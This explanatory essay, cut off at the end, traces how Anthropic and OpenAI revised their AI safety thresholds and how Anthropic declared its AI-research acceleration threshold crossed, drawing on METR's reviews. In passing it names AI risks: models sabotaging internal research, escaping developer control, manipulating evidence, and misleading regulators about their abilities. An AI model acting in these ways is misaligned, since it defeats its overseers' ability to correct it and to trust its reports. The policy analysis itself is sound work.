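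## How AI companies changed their promises before the next threshold

The thresholds that models had reached by early 2026 mostly required safeguards that a company could build without stopping work. Later thresholds would require much more, such as keeping a model's weights safe from foreign intelligence services. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to wait for such protections, at a time when, by its own account, none of its models yet required them. OpenAI had given itself a way to relax its safeguards in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft also rewrote and then removed a threshold in their commercial contract.

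### The pause promise and its exceptions

Anthropic promised, in bold type in its 2023 policy, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", so the promise did not depend on rivals making the same one.

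At first, Anthropic allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that the company widened this exception in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, even if that developer was not close to causing a catastrophe. In return, Anthropic would invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected another developer's weaker protections as a reason to lower its own, because this could lead to a "race to the bottom".

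The wider clause was in a footnote. On the first page of the 2024 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers therefore thought the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in the spring of 2025, shortly before it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below. It withdrew that promise on March 31 because thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It was still planning ahead, since it added a new weapons threshold in the same update.

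Eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers. It argued in the same log that the weapons danger it had in mind required many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to give them that access than theft by an employee. This is a substantive argument about the danger, but Anthropic does not explain why it reached this conclusion so close to the deadline.

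### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. One threshold covers AI that could help a team of experts make a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that these attacks have not become significantly more likely. Making that argument would probably require security that could stop states from stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections like ASL-3 to more kinds of request, study the worst threats and advise policymakers about them.

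| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Reduce the risk with temporary measures, or restrict the model | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
| When rivals can affect the promise | In an extreme emergency | When one passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | From the start, for the strongest safeguards |
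| Protecting the weights from states | Make theft expensive at ASL-3, with more to follow at higher levels | Expected for AI that automates AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to models that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one year. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if a close rival is careless.

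Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, its channel for staff to report violations, and the rule that its board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But version 3.0 no longer contains the 2023 promise to manage the company's finances so it could afford a pause.

The main additions concern openness. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and its riskier internal ones. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals have similar ones, it must explain the comparison and get approval from the board and the trust. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers the most capable models and leaves out important information. They can criticise Anthropic's decision in public but cannot block it.

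Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as finding unusual ways to secure its model weights. It calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to make them easier just because it has failed to reach them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has the same main sections.

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The weaker safeguards therefore stay in place if nobody at Anthropic acts, and the Iran snapback showed how much such a default can matter.

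### Anthropic's reasons

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, gives the fullest defence of the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic makes the same case in the policy itself, saying that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

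Anthropic also argues that one company cannot build some of the safeguards alone. Karnofsky reports that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next weapons and research thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed hackers once it crossed them. He saw no way to have these defences ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged SL5, the highest of its security levels, "currently not possible". But Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4, the level below, for these thresholds. RAND's judgement therefore doesn't show that the required safeguards were impossible, although they may still have taken too long to build.

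Companies also have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so would trigger a heavy penalty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds, the old policy would have required it to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects Risk Reports to be more honest now that an alarming conclusion no longer carries a heavy penalty. American officials were under similar pressure not to call Morsi's removal a coup. Congress later let them waive the penalty for particular programmes but kept it as the default, whereas Anthropic removed its own.

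Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone else into acting. He expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. He thinks a company that paused during that time would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky's other argument is about motivation. He says the old policy worked well on jailbreaks because it got many departments to cooperate on a difficult but achievable goal. When preparing for the next level, however, staff could gamble on desperate projects, or improve security gradually and hope they would not need to meet the requirements soon. He compares this to a runner, who goes faster when chasing a personal record than when chasing a world record.

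Karnofsky argues against the alternative of Anthropic keeping the old promise until the last moment in case the safeguards became feasible. He says the promise was already distorting the company's work every day, and he thinks that abandoning it just as it was about to bind would have sent other companies a worse signal.

### The people who relied on the promise

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise whatever the consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credits the company for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. But he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still broke a promise people had relied on, and should expect them to trust its next promises less. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it.

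Habryka recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. They said this in response to the complaint that Anthropic was speeding up AI development. In one public exchange, a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy made clear what the limits were, not that they would never change.

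Another employee, Drake Thomas, concedes more. He thinks Anthropic and many of its staff presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. His account is strong evidence that people at Anthropic encouraged others to rely on the promise, but it is harder to establish how many did. Karnofsky replied that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it.

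Some objections concern the new policy's contents. In a follow-up, *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz points out that no Risk Report can automatically block a release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong. Mowshowitz also thinks the most likely situation is a close race against a less careful rival, in which Anthropic makes no promise to delay. Painter, METR's policy director, liked the greater openness but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. NASA similarly came to accept damaged O-rings over successive flights.

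Williams and Freund first viewed the update negatively but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not follow. They also value the new reports, especially those on models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

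Anthropic could have addressed some of these objections without restoring the pause. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. Competition does not explain why it did neither, since both would have been relatively small burdens.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

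In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

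The last condition is useful, and Anthropic's 2024 clause lacked it. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the least careful company still determines how far the others may go. The clause came only three months before OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology. OpenAI was preparing for a possible future rival and did not name one that had already made its safeguards pointless.

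The reasoning behind both companies' clauses is that a model adds little risk if similar models are already available. This works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose five companies each release an unguarded model. If a terrorist needs only one of them, the fifth release adds almost nothing. But suppose instead that each model has a separate 1 percent chance per year of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

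1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percent a year. Every company could say truthfully that it had added only about one percentage point, while together they had created nearly five times that risk. A rival's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for weaker filters on weapons advice than for weaker control over a company's own models.

### The contract that turned on artificial general intelligence

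The threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI publicly defined as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and received rights to its technology, except AGI. OpenAI presented the exception as a way for its nonprofit to keep the most powerful systems out of commercial deals.

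OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. A company usually loses by declaring that its model has crossed a safety threshold, but OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI because that could have reduced Microsoft's rights. Letting one interested party decide was a problem in both cases, although the likely error was declaring AGI too early and a safety threshold too late.

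The two companies had also privately agreed on a different definition of AGI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but a profit target protects investors, and a dangerous model could appear long before OpenAI reached it.

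In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Even a verified declaration would therefore no longer have denied Microsoft access to AGI.

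Six months later, the companies removed what remained of the clause, according to The Decoder. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". There is no public record that OpenAI ever declared AGI under the contract.

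OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the April change, chiefly flexibility and predictability, and cited no new evidence about its models. Fixed dates serve those aims better than a disputed definition. Microsoft could insist on the panel, and later on the dates, because OpenAI needed its agreement. The original exception was also supposed to protect the public, which had no such influence. OpenAI announced nothing in April to replace the nonprofit's lost power to withhold AGI.

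### Knowledge, competition and hindsight

Anthropic changed its promise when it already thought the next thresholds might be near. In the Roadmap it published with version 3.0, it expected that AI might automate research as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic changed its promises partly because it had learned more. Test results had proved ambiguous, and detailed lists of controls, written years ahead, could lead its security staff to do the wrong work. It had good reason to replace those lists with a requirement to make a strong argument. But it could still have promised to wait until it could make that argument, and it does promise this if it has a clear lead. It won't wait if a careless rival is close behind, even if its model is just as dangerous. Judging by the text of the policy, competition was the deciding reason Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

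The policy's text can't show what kind of competition Anthropic feared most, because a company worried that reckless rivals would take over the field could write the same policy as one worried about losing customers. Anthropic's own people also give different accounts of what changed, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He says the revision mainly corrected design flaws and was not prompted by a recent loss of hope for regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic gives more weight to the political climate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

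Hindsight bias could have led people at Anthropic to misremember how firm the promise had been. Karnofsky writes that he always thought of the first policy as a version to improve on, and even Habryka agrees that he has been consistent about this. Anthropic has been less consistent. In 2023 it called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy, but in 2026 Kaplan denied making "any kind of U-turn". Kaplan may have misremembered, or he may have been defending his employer. Outcome bias seems to have mattered less, because neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky based the case for the change on the absence of a catastrophe since 2023.

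According to Thomas, many staff could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. That was four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and more than a year before it announced that it would drop its pause promise. The early drafts might show whether competition or the policy's design flaws first motivated the change, but Anthropic has not published them.

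## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing to sell shares to the public that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Karnofsky had thought the company might cross this threshold within two years. It is the only threshold that can still require Anthropic to delay a model, and it is unusually well documented. Anthropic surveyed its staff about an early version, published its rewordings, and later let outside reviewers see some of its private data.

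Anthropic set this threshold out of concern that AI will help build better AI, which will then help build even better AI. This process is known as recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic thinks it could make the other dangers on its list develop very quickly.

### A definition that kept changing

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. In version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the entry-level test and set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. It adjusted the definition in April and again on July 8, in version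 3.4.

A model can meet the July definition in either of two ways. The first, replacement, requires that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, acceleration, requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

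Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make training 9 times as effective. These gains multiply from year to year, so a company that has doubled its rate of progress would get a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in one year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

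| Definition | What makes it easier to meet | What makes it harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Automating entry-level research work (2025) | Junior work is enough | The model has to do all of that work |
| Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one (February 2026) | AI need not replace anyone | Progress as a whole has to speed up |
| Replacement or acceleration (July 2026) | Expected progress counts, and AI need only be a plausible cause | Progress has to be twice as fast as the best earlier period, and likely to accelerate further |

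Dropping the entry-level test raised the threshold considerably, because a company could probably automate its junior research work long before its overall rate of progress doubled. The test was partly meant to address Anthropic's worry that a model able to do research inside the company might sabotage it. Version 3.4 addresses that risk with a separate threshold for misaligned models in sensitive roles.

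Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose the best earlier rate of progress was 10 points a year on some scale, and that the rate would now be 6 without AI but is 13 with it. AI has more than doubled the rate, but the threshold has not been crossed, because progress must also be twice as fast as in the best earlier period, which would take 20 points a year. Anthropic argued that in such a case the forces slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, so there would be no runaway acceleration to warn about.

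This is a reasonable account of what the threshold is for, and Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the revision made the threshold harder to meet, and it took effect a week before the date of Anthropic's next model assessment. The revision also made the threshold harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can try to measure how fast AI advanced between 2018 and 2024, but identifying the best period Anthropic has observed over three or more model generations depends partly on the company's own records.

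The words "observe or expect" have the opposite effect, letting Anthropic declare the threshold crossed before it has measured a crossing. This is useful for a danger that could grow quickly. But the declaration then rests on a forecast, and Anthropic's own employees are the people best placed to make it.

### Sixteen members of staff

The entry-level test still applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Part of the evidence that the model had not met it was a survey described in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially said this was likely or already possible, but after Anthropic questioned those five again, its final count was zero.

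Following up on a surprising answer can be reasonable, since a person who says that a model can already replace a junior researcher may have an easier job in mind than the one in the policy. But people who said it couldn't may also have misread the question, and nobody followed up with them. Because Anthropic questioned only the five who said yes, the number of yes answers could fall but not rise.

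Suppose four of the 16 believe a model could replace a junior researcher and the other 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer. Three of the four believers would then say yes, and so would three of the other 12. If the company questioned only those six again, it would find the three mistakes and report three believers, missing the fourth, who said no by mistake. It would have found all four if it had questioned all 16 again.

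This assumes that people say exactly what they think the second time. Staff who notice that their employer followed up only with those who gave the inconvenient answer may take it as a hint to change it. Karnofsky has described the pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked such abilities, and a one-sided follow-up can bias the result in that direction without anyone intending it. Questioning all 16 again would have taken little effort, as would adding a few of the other 11 to the follow-up and hiding everyone's first answer from the interviewer.

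The sample of 16 was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought replacement possible, a random sample of that size would include none of them about 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185). Even in a perfectly run survey, finding no one who thought so would therefore be weak evidence that hardly anyone at the company did.

Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, also in February, to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that argument inadequate. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had found people poor at judging such things. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the details of the follow-up were in a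 document that Anthropic shared with the reviewers but did not publish.

The survey answers were relevant to full automation, since a model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace a whole research department. But METR raised the more basic objection that AI could speed up research substantially well before full automation, a possibility Anthropic's argument had missed. By July, Anthropic needed to measure that kind of acceleration above all.

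METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but this doesn't show that the survey was reliable, because it could easily have produced the same answer if the conclusion had been wrong.

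### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report appeared in August 2026 and covered its models as of July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's main software. In the public version of the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

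Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative.

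The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it suggested that the company was well short of the threshold. Anthropic's own figures put it close to the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The wording also described only the present, while the July definition counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as much as one it has observed. A company that measures 1.97 and thinks the trend is upward therefore has difficulty explaining why it has not crossed the threshold.

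METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of METR's researchers leaned towards thinking they had not. The two judgements are consistent because METR regards the threshold as an early warning, which is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The low risk in July therefore does not show that Anthropic was right to wait.

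Anthropic's policy did not require this outside review, because the company had not judged that any of its models had crossed the research threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review anyway but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The policy therefore does not require an outside review before the company has decided whether its models have crossed the threshold, which is when one would be most useful. METR saw the private figures because Anthropic had volunteered for a wider investigation.

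Fewer Anthropic employees could check the figures, too. Until July, the company promised to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. Since version 3.4, it has promised the complete report to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with a few redactions. Anthropic said that some information relevant to its risk assessment had become too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

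### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR carried out the wider investigation between August 12 and October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

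Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

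Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. The faster pace looks more lasting when unreleased internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore miss that the threshold has been crossed, even when they measure carefully.

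METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. One researcher at the company thought hiring was the biggest factor.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks these numbers cross the threshold because progress has roughly doubled and AI is plausibly the main cause, which is what the policy describes. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

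A stricter reading gives a different answer. The policy compares the current rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI. Take METR's figure of 1.9 and suppose that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase of 0.9. AI has then added 0.72 and other causes 0.18, so without AI the rate would have been 1.18 times the old one:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

AI would then have made progress about 60 percent faster, not twice as fast. The starting point is also somewhat uncertain, because METR noted that the earlier period might have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest period. Both points weaken the case that a crossing was observed in October, but they matter much less if Anthropic expects the rate to keep rising.

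Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing power for their experiments too. If labour and computing power matter equally, and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, the required increase in labour is the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

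Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted by emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The two figures may agree by coincidence, but the calculation shows how staff could feel ten times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

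Anthropic could remove any confidential information from METR's public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. The details of bottlenecks could show whether the acceleration will continue, and a company would use the forecasts to say that it expects a doubling.

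Anthropic has a real argument for redaction, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in the hands of a careless rival. The method would also be commercially valuable, so redacting it would serve both safety and profit. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

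The investigation was narrower than METR had planned. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. Anthropic still gave METR more information than any policy required, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

Mowshowitz was surprised that the findings surprised anyone, because Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5 in one system card and about 1.7 in another. He contrasts these with the forecast of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Because Greenblatt made his forecast beforehand, it shows how unlikely a doubling seemed to a well-informed outsider, without the distortion of hindsight.

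### How Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. In its November 2 filing, which Cotra quotes, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected.

The day before that declaration, Anthropic released the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In a summary included in the card, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above" an earlier one on tasks with checkable results but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The declaration and the system card could reasonably be read as conflicting.

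METR's remark in the system card is consistent with the filing. The remark is about AI replacing researchers, while the filing relies on AI accelerating research, and AI can double the pace of research while people still do an essential part of it. The dates also differ. METR's summary gives its view as of September 23, before METR had finished its longer investigation, and was nearly seven weeks old when Anthropic published it. But someone who read only the system card would have learned that full automation was unlikely, and might not have guessed that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

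A company has stronger reasons to be candid in a share-sale filing than in a safety report. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, so the company's lawyers have reason to disclose a risk early. Investors also may not mind learning that the company's products help to improve its next ones, since this could make it look like a good investment. A safety report isn't written for investors, and declaring there that the threshold has been crossed mainly invites questions about why the company is carrying on.

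Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would be more honest about its models once an alarming finding no longer carried a heavy penalty. The research threshold is the first good test of that prediction, and the result is mixed. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed on the basis of expected progress, when it could have argued that it had not observed a doubling. It also let outsiders examine the evidence. But in August, when Anthropic already had little penalty to fear, its public denial was firmer than its private estimate supported, so a penalty is evidently not the only thing that makes a company reluctant to declare a crossing.

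The declaration came almost four months after July 15, when a crossing was already plausible. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in nearly eight months. Brinsa argues that once a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen in the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure.

### What the declaration set in motion

Under the 2023 policy, crossing the threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant a pause. Version 3.4 lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. It will pursue ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It will log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, try to become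 better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish the results, with at least one independent reviewer.

These measures are worthwhile, but most are goals with no fixed standard of success, and none requires Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. It says a developer with such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that training has not given it dangerous goals. The developer should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

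The declaration does make Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay relevant. One applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and the other only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. If Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, neither promise requires it to delay. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic added safeguards because it was unsure about Claude Opus 4.

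The declaration should also affect the next Risk Report, due by about February 2027. If that report covers a model that meets the threshold and leaves out as much as METR's report did, Anthropic must get a full outside review. The reviewers will see the private version and should publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it.

On November 30, twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further steps. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, delay some pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text), and limit some releases. None of these steps is on the policy's list of planned measures for this threshold, so in this respect Anthropic went further than it had promised.

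In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) introduces the steps as a demonstration of the company's belief in five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. It is hard to credit the threshold with these steps, because Amodei had already called on the industry in September to slow down, before Anthropic declared the threshold crossed. The acceleration that led to the declaration probably also led to the essay, and Amodei might have announced the same steps if the policy had contained no threshold for AI research.

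Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is very different from the one in the 2023 pause promise, because a company can have unready safeguards for years and still believe that safe AI is possible.

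Suppose Anthropic produces a better internal model every 60 days, and work on each model can't begin until the previous one is available to help. A two-week wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days. A company progressing at twice its old rate would then progress at 2 × 60/74, or about 1.6 times the old rate. If new models came every 30 days, the wait would reduce the rate to about 1.4 times the old one. The wait would therefore slow progress more as the cycle became shorter, which is sensible for a rule that limits speed.

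These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the two weeks. If that model was nearly as good, the wait would slow Anthropic very little. The wait could still be useful for testing, since a model that helps to train its successor can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. But two weeks is short for testing. METR needed eleven weeks to study Anthropic's research, and it did not test the unreleased models itself.

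Amodei calls the measures first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time. Until then, the company can drop them without the board vote and public record that changing its Responsible Scaling Policy would require.

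## Public red lines for AI and who must respond to them

A company can revise the thresholds it sets for itself, as Anthropic did several times before it declared one crossed. Scientists, campaigners and governments have drawn red lines for AI that no company can revise, but they have rarely decided who must act when a model crosses one.

### What the scientists agreed in Beijing

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of their statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must never:

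- be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence"
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm"
- be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines

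Three of the five red lines forbid an ability, so a model can cross them in a laboratory before it has harmed anyone. The scientists wanted precise tests for every line before there was a real risk that a model would cross it, and they put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and to bar countries without adequate rules from global markets.

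*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day were enthusiastic. But the statement did not bind any government. The scientists followed up later that year in Venice with IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which proposed that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such red lines.

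### An agreement by the end of 2026

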